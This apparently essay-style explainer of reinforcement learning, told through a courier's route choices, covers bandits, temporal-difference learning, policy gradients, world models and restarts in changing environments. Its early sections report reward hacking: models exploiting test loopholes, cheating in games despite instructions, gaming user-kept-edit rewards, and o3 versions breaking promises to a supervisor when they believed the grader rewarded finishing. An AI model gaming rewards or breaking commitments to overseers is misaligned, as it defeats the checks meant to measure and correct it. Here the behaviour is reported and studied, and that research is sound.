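Comparing different companies' models also reveals little about what reinforcement learning contributes, but comparing two related models reveals more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use software tools and found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of any model, 13.9%. R1-Zero was produced by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, calls this difference suggestive but warns that it concerns one family of models under one set of tasks. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high exploit rate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also trained partly by reinforcement learning, both scored 0%.

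Builders do better to close a loophole than to forbid its use, because telling a model not to cheat helps only partly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played text games that contained deliberate loopholes. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and most models cheated more as the games got harder. When the models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated tended to cheat again.

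### When a good proxy stops being one

Some rewards are sound when the builder chooses them but go wrong later. Suppose the firm can't time the courier's trips but has an electronic reader at the start of route A. It knows that A is 10 minutes quicker than B, so it gives a reward of +10 whenever the van passes the reader. As long as A stays quicker, this reward teaches the right policy.

Then the bridge on route A closes. A courier with the original reward would see its reward fall from −20 to −50 on the first morning and would soon try B. With the reader, the reward is still +10, so the courier keeps taking A, and each trip takes 20 minutes longer than it would on B. No method for tracking change can help, because the data it learns from has not changed.

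Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, trace this kind of mistake to confusing means with ends. The rewards people write often combine what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. Passing the reader is only a means to a quick delivery, so it is worth rewarding only while it leads to one. Bowling and colleagues define a goal without mentioning the environment, so a reward that captures the goal stays correct when the environment changes. This supports rewarding results wherever someone can measure them, and putting advice about means into a potential, where outdated advice only slows the agent down.

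The agent's own learning can also make a proxy unreliable. In Cursor's case, code edits that users kept were a good sign until Composer learnt to avoid risky edits by asking questions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked this process in several small language models by recording their true performance alongside the reward that trained them. Cheating began as true performance levelled off in two of the models and as it fell in two others. In the first two, honest improvement probably raised both scores until further improvement became difficult and cheating became the easier way to earn more reward. A builder who compared the scores only at the start would have concluded that the reward was fine. The models also cheated on harder programming problems outside their training, though less often.

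So the builder needs a measurement of results that the agent doesn't learn from. The courier's firm could time one trip a week with a stopwatch. It would then discover the closed bridge within a week, which it could never do from the reader alone.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

Researchers also disagree about how earning reward changes an agent. Some think a successful agent comes to pursue reward itself, while others think reward only strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived.

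In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that reward reinforces an agent's computations and does not necessarily become its goal. For example, a trainer might reward a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes. But it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, and pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer cares about rubbish, which is a bad outcome by the standards it has learnt.

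One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. TurnTrout answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but produced animals that want food and company. Similarly, one artificial agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and it learnt to run right instead of seeking the coin.

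TurnTrout's essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, cites an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A courier who keeps estimates of future reward for A and B and picks the larger is choosing by reward, unlike one acting from habit.

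In a later essay, TurnTrout argues that most reward hacking isn't evidence against his view. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass a test, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never rewrote its own reward function when it could. But he withdraws one of his original arguments. He had assumed that an agent has learned nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it then. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen such thoughts from the start.

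The best evidence that this happens comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what leadership wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

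Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which turned out to be necessary for finishing its task. The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The gap between the two copies widened during training. Early on, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%.

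The researchers had to set the grader against another authority because, in earlier trials, a model that learnt only what one party preferred often assumed that the others wanted the same. A change in its behaviour could then have been an attempt to please any of them. They also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. Across 14 programming tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew on average during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

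A fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means can't explain these results, since both copies would have had it. OpenAI also reports that o3 reasoned more about how it was being graded as the same kind of training went on. However, the saved versions had received no safety training, and the increase did not appear on every task. The method also does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning on the subject was so convoluted that it allowed almost any interpretation.

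The study doesn't meet TurnTrout's test for proving him wrong. He asked for a model that chooses reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and that tries to influence the reward signal. The o3 models finished the task and didn't try to influence the signal. He also seems right about the mechanism, since working out what the grader wants is a behaviour that earns reward, and training strengthens it like any other such behaviour. But his expectation that reward would remain a secondary concern looks doubtful for language models trained this way.

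The two kinds of agent fail differently when conditions change. An agent with fixed habits keeps doing what used to be rewarded until new rewards retrain it. A reward-seeking agent can switch as soon as it learns that the grader rewards something else, which is useful if the grader is right. But it will follow a faulty grader just as readily, and it may stop behaving well once it predicts that its actions won't be graded.

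## Learning from reward without knowing how the world works

An agent with a well-chosen reward may still not know how the world works. Without a model, it relies on samples instead. It acts, observes the reward, and slightly adjusts its behaviour or its estimates. Over many trials, good and bad luck largely cancel out.

### Comparing each reward with the average

The gradient bandit is one of the simplest methods of this kind. (A bandit is a repeated choice between actions with uncertain payoffs, like a row of slot machines.) The agent keeps a number H(a) for each action, called its preference, and takes action a with probability

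π(a) = exp(H(a)) / Σ exp(H(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Only the differences between preferences matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them changes nothing. After each reward R, the agent updates the preference for the action a that it took, and for every other action b:

H(a) ← H(a) + α(R − R̄)(1 − π(a))

H(b) ← H(b) − α(R − R̄)π(b)

Here α is the step size and R̄ is the running average of the rewards. An action becomes more likely when its reward is above this average and less likely when it is below.

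Suppose the courier starts with both preferences at zero, so each route has a probability of 50%. The running average is −25 and α is 0.1. A trip by route A earns −20, which is 5 above the average, so H(A) rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and H(B) falls by 0.25. The probability of taking A rises to 62%. A trip by B would have earned −30, which is 5 below the average, and changed the preferences in the same way.

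Every reward is negative, so without the average, a trip by A would lower H(A) by 1 and a trip by B would raise it by 1.5. The mean change over many coin tosses is still 0.25, but the change now varies much more from trip to trip. Sutton and Barto prove that subtracting a baseline such as this average leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action. In their test with ten actions and rewards near 4, the agent learnt much more slowly without a baseline.

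### How value spreads backwards

The gradient bandit works when each action's reward arrives immediately. On a longer journey, a wrong turn may bring no penalty until the courier reaches a dead end ten minutes later. The credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a reward.

Temporal-difference learning addresses it by using each estimate to correct the one before. When the agent moves from state Sₜ to state Sₜ₊₁ and receives reward Rₜ₊₁, it computes the temporal-difference error:

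δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ).

V(Sₜ) is the agent's estimate of the value of the state it has left, V(Sₜ₊₁) is its estimate for the state it has reached, and γ is the discount factor. The agent then adds αδₜ to V(Sₜ). Sutton and Barto compare this to a driver who expects a 30-minute journey home but is still in a traffic jam after 25 minutes, with another 25 to go. The driver can raise the original estimate towards 50 minutes before getting home.

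Learning one guess from another often makes better use of the data than averaging final results. Suppose eight trips pass through a junction, and six end with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. Only one of them reached the junction from a certain side street, and it ended with 0. An agent that averages final results gives the side street a value of 0. Temporal-difference learning, applied to these eight trips until its estimates settle, gives it 0.75, because the street led to the junction, whose average reward was 0.75. If the Markov property holds, 0.75 is the better estimate, because how the courier reached the junction doesn't affect what happens next.

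Q-learning applies the same idea to actions. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and reaching state S′, the agent makes this update:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)].

Q(S, A) is the estimated value of taking A in S, and maxₐ Q(S′, a) is the highest estimate among the actions available in S′. The expression in square brackets is again a temporal-difference error.

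Suppose the courier walks down a corridor in three steps, and the last step earns a reward of 10. Going forward is the only action, so the maximum is over a single value. All values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After pass 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Correct value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

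On the first pass only the last step earns anything, and its value moves halfway from 0 to 10. On the second pass, step 2 leads to a step worth 5, so its value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The third pass updates the steps as follows:

- Step 1: 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 2.25 − 0) = 1.01
- Step 2: 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5
- Step 3: 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75

Value therefore spreads backwards from the reward by one step per pass. In a 100-step corridor, the first step's value would stay at zero until the hundredth pass.

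Where the agent has a choice of actions, the maximum lets Q-learning estimate the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one, but the agent may earn less reward as it learns. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 100 for stepping off the edge, and it makes one move in ten at random. Q-learning learnt the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and random moves sometimes took the agent over. A related method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. It learnt a longer, safer path and earned more reward during learning.

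Taking the maximum also favours estimates that are too optimistic by chance. If twenty side streets all average 30 minutes and the courier has tried each one twice, the street with the best average so far will probably seem to take less than 30 minutes. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience, and using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

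### What happens when the reward disappears

Q-learning's convergence theorem requires a single finite MDP, bounded rewards, endless trials of every action in every state, and step sizes that add up to infinity but whose squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the agent correct an initial error of any size, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random outcomes die away. For example, the step size α can be 1 on the first update, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on.

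A changing environment breaks the assumption of a single MDP. Suppose the reward at the end of the corridor disappears after the third pass, so the correct value of every step is now zero. On the next pass, the value of step 3 halves to 4.38, but the value of step 1 rises from 1.01 to 2.53 because step 2 still has its old value. Step 1 rises for two more passes, to 4.30, before it begins to fall, because the effect of the old reward is still spreading to earlier steps when the effect of its loss has only begun to follow. Shrinking step sizes slow the recovery further, since after 1,000 updates the next one corrects only about a thousandth of the error, so agents in changing environments often use a constant step size.

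### Why policy gradients need many trials

A table of values is impractical when there are too many states to visit. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, usually the weights of a neural network, which are written θ. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams developed in the late 1980s. At the end of an episode, such as one complete delivery, it makes this update for every action the agent took:

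θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇ln π(A|S, θ).

G is the return from that action onward, and b is a baseline. The last term, ∇ln π(A|S, θ), is the direction to change the weights to make A more likely in S. If there is only one state and the weights are action preferences, this is the gradient bandit algorithm. The agent needs no model of the environment because it learns from the states and rewards it encounters.

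The drawback is that individual updates are noisy. Suppose a courier makes nine correct turns and one wrong one, fails to deliver the parcel, and receives a reward below the baseline. The update makes all ten turns less likely. Successful trips make the nine good turns more likely again, so the updates are correct on average, but the courier needs many deliveries to learn which turns are good.

Actor-critic methods reduce the noise. The policy is the actor, and a second set of estimates, the critic, predicts values. The temporal-difference error replaces G − b, so the agent can judge each turn by where it led. However, errors in the critic's estimates push the policy in the wrong direction.

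Language models have an extreme version of the credit assignment problem because their actions are tokens, and an answer may contain thousands. *ARCA* (2026) describes a setting in which a program checks the finished answer and gives it one reward, which weights the update for every token. There is no critic, and the usual baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, much like the courier's running average.

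*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the preference for policy gradients to vocabulary size, since Q-learning would have to find the maximum over 32,000 to 128,000 actions at every token. That can't be the whole reason, because a language model already computes a score for every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. Learning accurate values is probably harder than computing the maximum. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that researchers have tried giving language models critics and stores of old experience, and that both do worse than simple policy gradients.

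### How much one reward can tell

Information theory gives a rough idea of how many trials an agent needs. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If the answer is almost certainly no, hearing "no" provides very little information.

The essay *bits per sample* applies this to an agent that succeeds with probability p. Someone who shows it the correct answer supplies −log₂ p bits. A reward that only marks success or failure supplies, on average, at most

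−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The courier has to make ten correct turns, each between two streets, so the chance of success, p, is 1/1,024 at the start. A dispatcher who lists the turns supplies 10 bits. A reward at the end of the trip supplies about 0.011 bits on average, roughly 900 times less, because a successful trip carries the full 10 bits but happens only once in 1,024 attempts. The discussion collected in *sft v rl* (2025) makes this point and attributes the limit to the single pass-or-fail reward, not to reinforcement learning itself. If the courier were rewarded for each correct turn, every turn would supply one bit.

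Long episodes make the problem worse because each reward takes more computing to obtain. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. He estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its duration, while reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long chains of reasoning and less than 1 bit per million on tasks that take a million tokens.

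In *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines trained a language model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. They then froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on with 3 million numbers. It learnt as well as the full model did, as one would expect with so little to store.

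These figures are upper limits on what an agent can learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Some bits are also much more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work*, a self-described speculative essay, points out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which pretraining never does. It suggests this is because most of what pretraining teaches is unrelated to the task, whereas a reward for success concerns only the task. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers gives it a signal on every token but usually works less well than policy gradients.

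The two views are compatible because an agent that is already nearly competent needs only a few relevant bits of information, while an agent that starts from nothing needs many, and failures provide very few.

### Practising in a learned model

An agent can learn more from each trial by building a model as it goes. Dyna-Q, which Sutton developed around 1990, is a simple way to do this. After each real step, the agent makes a Q-learning update and records in its model which state and reward followed its action. It then picks n recorded steps at random and makes the same kind of update for each, as though it had just taken that step again.

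After one pass down the corridor, the courier's model contains all three steps. The courier can then replay them to bring the values arbitrarily close to 8.1, 9 and 10 without walking the corridor again.

Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q in a maze with 47 positions. Without replay, the agent took about 25 trips to find a nearly optimal route. With 5 replayed steps for each real one, it took about five trips, and with 50 it took three. The first trip lasted about 1,700 steps in every case because the agent had not yet found a reward to replay.

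Replay also helps an agent react to a change, especially if it replays the steps affected by the change. A method called prioritised sweeping starts from the state whose value has changed and works backwards through the states that lead to it. In mazes, this method often finds the best route 5 to 10 times faster than replaying steps at random.

Dyna-Q simply remembers the last result of each action, which is no use to an agent that never sees exactly the same image twice. More recent agents train a neural network to predict what will happen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how this works in Dreamer, a family of such agents. The network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change and what reward will follow. An actor then practises on imagined sequences, and a critic learns from this target:

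Vₜ^λ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁^λ].

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and V(zₜ₊₁) is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the target relies on that estimate. When λ is 0, the target is the same as in temporal-difference learning. When λ is 1, the target adds up the imagined rewards to the end of the sequence and uses the critic only to estimate later rewards.

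Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied this approach to the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learnt a model of the game that predicted how objects interact more accurately than earlier models had. It then practised inside the model, where a learned reward model judged whether it had completed each task. They report that it learnt to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, from recorded data alone, without practising in the real game. This matters for agents, such as robots, that can't safely learn by trial and error. But the rules of Minecraft don't change, so the recordings never went out of date.

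### When a learned model misleads

A learned model reduces the number of real trials an agent needs, which is useful when those trials are hard to run and the model predicts well. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that agents trained on a model's simulated experience need much less real experience than agents without a model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) adds that the model must closely reproduce the environment.

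Small errors add up over a long imagined sequence. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. Training the policy makes this worse because it favors actions with the highest predicted reward, including rewards that exist only because the model is wrong. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that the agent reaches only after its policy has changed. One remedy, used by the robotics system World-VLA-Loop, is to run the new policy, add the results to the model's training data, and repeat.

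A change in the environment can also make a good model wrong, and whether the agent recovers can depend on whether the change makes the environment worse or better. In another maze, Sutton and Barto blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Dyna-Q kept planning to use the short path, ran into the barrier, corrected its model and eventually found the new route. In a third maze, they opened a shortcut and left the old path as it was. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut because its model still had a wall there, and more planning made it less likely to explore that part of the maze.

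A courier with a learned model therefore discovers that a bridge has closed when its plan fails, but may never discover that the bridge has reopened. An agent without a model can make the same mistake, but planning reinforces it. A variant, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut because it gives a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried recently.

### What pretraining supplies

The other way to reduce the number of trials is to start with knowledge from elsewhere. *Bits per sample* gives the example of a model completing "The sky is". In pretraining, the text provides the next word, "blue", and the update immediately makes the model more likely to predict it. An untrained model that learnt only from reward would have to guess from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, and almost every guess would be wrong.

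Suppose the courier has studied an old map and now gets each turn right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all ten turns right rises from 1 in 1,024 to 35%, and the reward at the end of each trip now provides about 0.93 bits of information, more than 80 times as much as before. The map has made success common enough for the courier to learn the rest of the route from reward.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified language model in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. If the pretrained model already has a reasonable chance of giving the right answer, policy gradients can make that answer nearly certain, and the number of rewards they need is roughly inversely proportional to that chance. If the model does no better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For a courier guessing between two streets at each turn,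 that means about a thousand rewards for ten turns and about a million for twenty.

A reward for each correct step removes most of this difficulty, because the number then grows only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that every question has exactly one right answer, so the problem is probably less severe for tasks such as programming, where many answers are acceptable.

This explains much of how companies now train language models. According to *How Can LLM RL Work*, they often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on examples similar to the tasks it will face. This raises its success rate before reinforcement learning begins.

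Besides pretraining, a builder can keep success within reach by starting with easy tasks and making them harder as the agent improves. In games, the agent can play against copies of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near 50%, where each result is most informative. The Go program AlphaGo learnt partly this way and found moves that no human player had taught it.

Prior knowledge is less helpful when it is out of date. If an old map leads a courier to turn left 99% of the time at a junction where the left-hand street has since closed, the courier will try the right-hand street on only one trip in 100. A courier without the map, choosing at random, would try it on about half of trips.

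## Keeping estimates up to date as the environment changes

An agent's past experience can mislead it when the environment changes. Suppose a courier estimates how long two routes take and picks the one with the lower estimate. Route A takes 20 minutes on each of the courier's first 100 trips and 40 minutes on every trip after that, while route B always takes 30. If the estimate for A is a plain average of all its trips, then after k slow ones it is (100 × 20 + 40k) / (100 + k) minutes, which exceeds 30 only when k is more than 100. The courier therefore takes the slow route 101 times before switching, and loses almost 17 hours compared with taking route B.

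### Giving recent trips more weight

An agent gets a plain average if it uses a step size of 1/n for the nth reward. With a constant step size α, every result corrects the same fraction of the error:

Qₙ₊₁ = Qₙ + α(Rₙ − Qₙ) = αRₙ + (1 − α)Qₙ.

Here Qₙ is the estimate before the nth trip and Rₙ is the result of that trip. Qₙ was itself built in the same way from Rₙ₋₁ and Qₙ₋₁, so we can substitute for it, then for Qₙ₋₁, and so on back to the start:

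Qₙ₊₁ = (1 − α)ⁿQ₁ + αRₙ + α(1 − α)Rₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²Rₙ₋₂ + … + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹R₁.

The weights add up to 1, so this is still an average, but each result counts only 1 − α times as much as the one after it. With α at 0.1, the latest trip has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and a trip ten mornings earlier 3.5%.

If the courier's estimate starts at 20 minutes, it reaches 40 − 20 × 0.9ᵏ after k slow trips. The estimate is 29.4 minutes after six trips and 30.4 after seven, so the courier switches after seven and loses 70 minutes instead of 1,010. With α at 0.5, the courier switches after two slow trips.

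The price of a quick reaction is noise. Suppose trip times vary at random around the true average with variance σ². At each update, the new trip adds α²σ² to the variance of the estimate, and the old estimate passes on (1 − α)² of its own variance. Once the variance V has settled, it satisfies V = α²σ² + (1 − α)²V, which gives

V = σ² × α / (2 − α).

That is about 5% of σ² when α is 0.1 and 33% when α is 0.5. If single trips have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the choice looks like this:

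| | Slow trips before switching | Typical error when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 100 trips | 101 | 1.0 minutes |
| α = 0.1 | 7 | 2.3 minutes |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 5.8 minutes |

The switching times in the table leave out the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a courier with α at 0.5 will overestimate a 20-minute route by more than 10 minutes, and so wrongly prefer B, about 4% of the time. With α at 0.1, this happens about once in 150,000 trips.

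Estimates lag behind gradual drift. If A gets six seconds slower with every trip, an estimate with α = 0.1 ends up a steady 54 seconds behind the true time. A plain average lags by half the total drift, which is about 10 minutes after 200 trips and keeps growing. A constant step size violates one of the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, because the squares of the step sizes add up to infinity. The estimates therefore never settle completely, which is appropriate in a changing environment because they need to keep adjusting.

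### Windows, restarts and alarms

A sliding window averages only the last W results. With W at 19, its estimate is exactly as noisy as one with a constant step size of 0.1. The window's estimate takes ten slow trips to rise above 30 minutes, three more than with the constant step size. But after 19 slow trips, the old times have no weight in the window's average, while they still have 14% of the weight with the constant step size. The window also has to store 19 numbers for each action instead of one.

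An agent can also restart on a schedule, discarding everything it has learnt after a set number of trips. This is crude, but it lets a builder use any learning method designed for a fixed environment, and that method's guarantees hold as long as the environment stays fixed between restarts. However, the agent discards good estimates along with bad ones, and a change just after a restart hurts its performance until the next one.

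Change detection keeps the old data until there is evidence that the environment has changed. For example, the courier could restart learning whenever the last four trips by A average more than 15 minutes above the earlier ones. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes per trip, an average of four has a standard deviation of 5, so a false alarm occurs on roughly one morning in 700. A slowdown from 20 minutes to 40 usually sets off the alarm within four trips. A slowdown to 32 may go unnoticed for longer, but the courier loses only 2 minutes a trip. Detection therefore suits rare, large changes, while a constant step size or a window suits drift.

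Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) point out in *DARLING* that setting step sizes, windows and restart schedules usually requires knowing in advance how often or how much the environment changes. Methods that detect changes can work without that knowledge and still, in principle, have the best possible guarantees.

### What change costs at best

Theorists compare such methods by their dynamic regret, the total loss against the best policy of the moment. When experience comes in episodes, it is the sum over episodes m of

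v*ₘ(s₁) − vπₘ(s₁),

where v*ₘ(s₁) is the value of the starting state under the best policy for episode m, and vπₘ(s₁) is its value under the agent's policy. The courier's 70 minutes on the slow route are dynamic regret.

The regret an agent can't avoid depends on how much the environment changes. Theorists measure this change with the variation budget, Δ. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) defines the budget in two parts. The first part covers rewards. For each step of an episode, it takes the largest change in reward for any state and action from one episode to the next, then adds up these changes over the whole run. The second part does the same for transitions, using the total change in the probabilities of the next states.

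Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so let the courier's reward be 1 minus the trip time in hours. When A slows from 20 minutes to 40, the reward falls from 2/3 to 1/3, which uses 1/3 of a unit of budget. The amount used is the same whether A slows overnight or by a minute a day for 20 days. It is also the same whether one action changes or a thousand change equally at the same moment, because only the largest change at each moment counts.

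Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, proved a bound for an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB. The algorithm divides the run into equal periods. At the start of each, it sets every action's value to the highest return possible, and lowers the values as results come in. It always takes the action with the highest value, so it keeps trying an action until the evidence has brought that value down. At the end of the period it forgets everything. Apart from constants and logarithms, its dynamic regret is at most

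S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) × Δ^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the total number of steps.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Suppose the agent restarts D times. It loses about √(T/D) in reward while learning a fixed environment for T/D steps, so it loses about √(TD) over D periods. Changes within a period also make the agent's estimates wrong by up to the amount of change since the last restart, which adds a loss of about ΔT/D over the run. More restarts increase the first loss and reduce the second. The two are equal when D is Δ^(2/3) × T^(1/3), and each is then about Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

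With a fixed budget, the average loss per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, and the average loss settles at a level proportional to the cube root of the rate of change. The environment must then change eight times more slowly for the loss to halve.

Suppose route A's travel time changes by 20 minutes ten times in a million trips, so Δ is 10/3. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is about 68 seconds a trip. With the same ten changes in 1,000 trips, it is 11 minutes a trip, which guarantees nothing, because a courier who always took the wrong route would lose only 10 minutes a trip. In general, the bound is informative only when T is larger than S × A × Δ × H³. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps per episode and a budget of 1, T must exceed ten billion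 steps.

Mao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat a certain bound in every environment, and that bound is only a factor of H^(1/3) below the one for RestartQ-UCB. These results concern the worst case, and many environments are much easier. RestartQ-UCB also needs to know Δ in advance to set its schedule. A second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, does not need Δ, but the bound that Gerogiannis and colleagues list for it has an extra term that grows as T^(3/4) and eventually exceeds the others.

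### Restarts that waste less

For ten changes in a million trips, RestartQ-UCB schedules about 177 restarts, so most of them discard estimates that were still good. Nonaka and colleagues propose three ways to reduce this waste.

A partial restart raises each value only by as much as the environment could have improved. Suppose the courier has learnt that A takes 40 minutes and B takes 30, and knows that neither can have got more than 5 minutes faster. A full restart sets both estimates to zero minutes. A partial restart sets them to 35 and 25, so the courier tries B first and needn't try A again unless B takes more than 35 minutes.

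An adaptive restart happens only when relearning is likely to pay. The agent measures how many episodes it took to learn the first time, and uses that number as the length of a window. It records the total reward in the first window, when it was still learning (L), in the best window so far (B) and in the latest one (C). If n windows remain, it restarts when

n × C < L + (n − 1) × B.

For example, let L be 40, B 100 and C 90. With ten windows to go, carrying on should earn 900, while restarting should earn 40 + 900 = 940, so the agent restarts. With five to go, carrying on should earn 450, while restarting should earn 40 + 400 = 440, so the agent carries on.

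A selective restart combines the two ideas. The agent compares each result with the last one it got from the same action in the same state. If the difference is smaller than the maximum the variation budget allows, the agent moves the values of the actions that led to that state in the same direction as the difference and leaves other values unchanged.

Compared with RestartQ-UCB, these methods reduced dynamic regret by up to 74% in randomly generated environments and by up to 91% in a combination-lock puzzle designed to be hard to explore. Partial restarts work best in a puzzle with rare reward, because learned values there can be far below the theoretical maximum. Both tests were simulations. Partial restarts also require knowing the variation budget in advance, and adaptive restarts require knowing the length of the run in advance. Adaptive restarts respond only to falling reward, so an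 improvement on a route the agent never takes won't trigger one.

### Whether an agent can do without advance knowledge

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a wrapper around an ordinary learning algorithm, designed to work without knowing in advance how much the environment changes. MASTER runs several copies of the algorithm on a random schedule, tests whether the results are worse than the algorithm's guarantee allows in a fixed environment, and restarts if they are. The paper gives a proof that MASTER achieves the best possible dynamic regret when the wrapped algorithm does well in a fixed environment and meets some mild conditions.

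A guarantee can be so loose that hardly anything violates it. Gerogiannis (2024) proved in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that MASTER's test never triggers in runs of practical length, so MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In simulated bandit problems with abrupt changes, methods built on standard change detection consistently did better.

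The DARLING paper calculates that, with a table of values, MASTER needs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its test can trigger. At a million episodes a second, that would take more than 440,000 years. Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the proof. MASTER decides at random when to start each copy, and one step of the proof assumes an event that changes the probabilities of those starts, but still uses the original probabilities. They believe the error can't be repaired.

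Gerogiannis is the lead author of both critiques and has a rival method to promote. But the objection about length is the one that matters to someone building an agent, and it would still apply even if someone fixed the proof.

The rival method, DARLING, is also a wrapper, but it looks for changes in the environment directly. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, in which it ignores the learner and chooses every action at random, and it uses the results only to detect changes. For each combination of state, action and step, it keeps a history of rewards. It also keeps a history for each possible next state, recording a one if the agent went there and a zero if it didn't. It runs a statistical test on every history to check for a shift in the average. If any test signals a shift, DARLING resets the learner and clears all the histories.

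Random probing is useful because it samples actions the learner has given up on, but it also loses some reward. If the courier tosses a coin for the route on one morning in 20, half of those trips go the wrong way and lose 10 minutes, an average of 15 seconds a trip across all trips. The number of histories can also become very large. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, there are 20,000 histories for rewards and two million for transitions.

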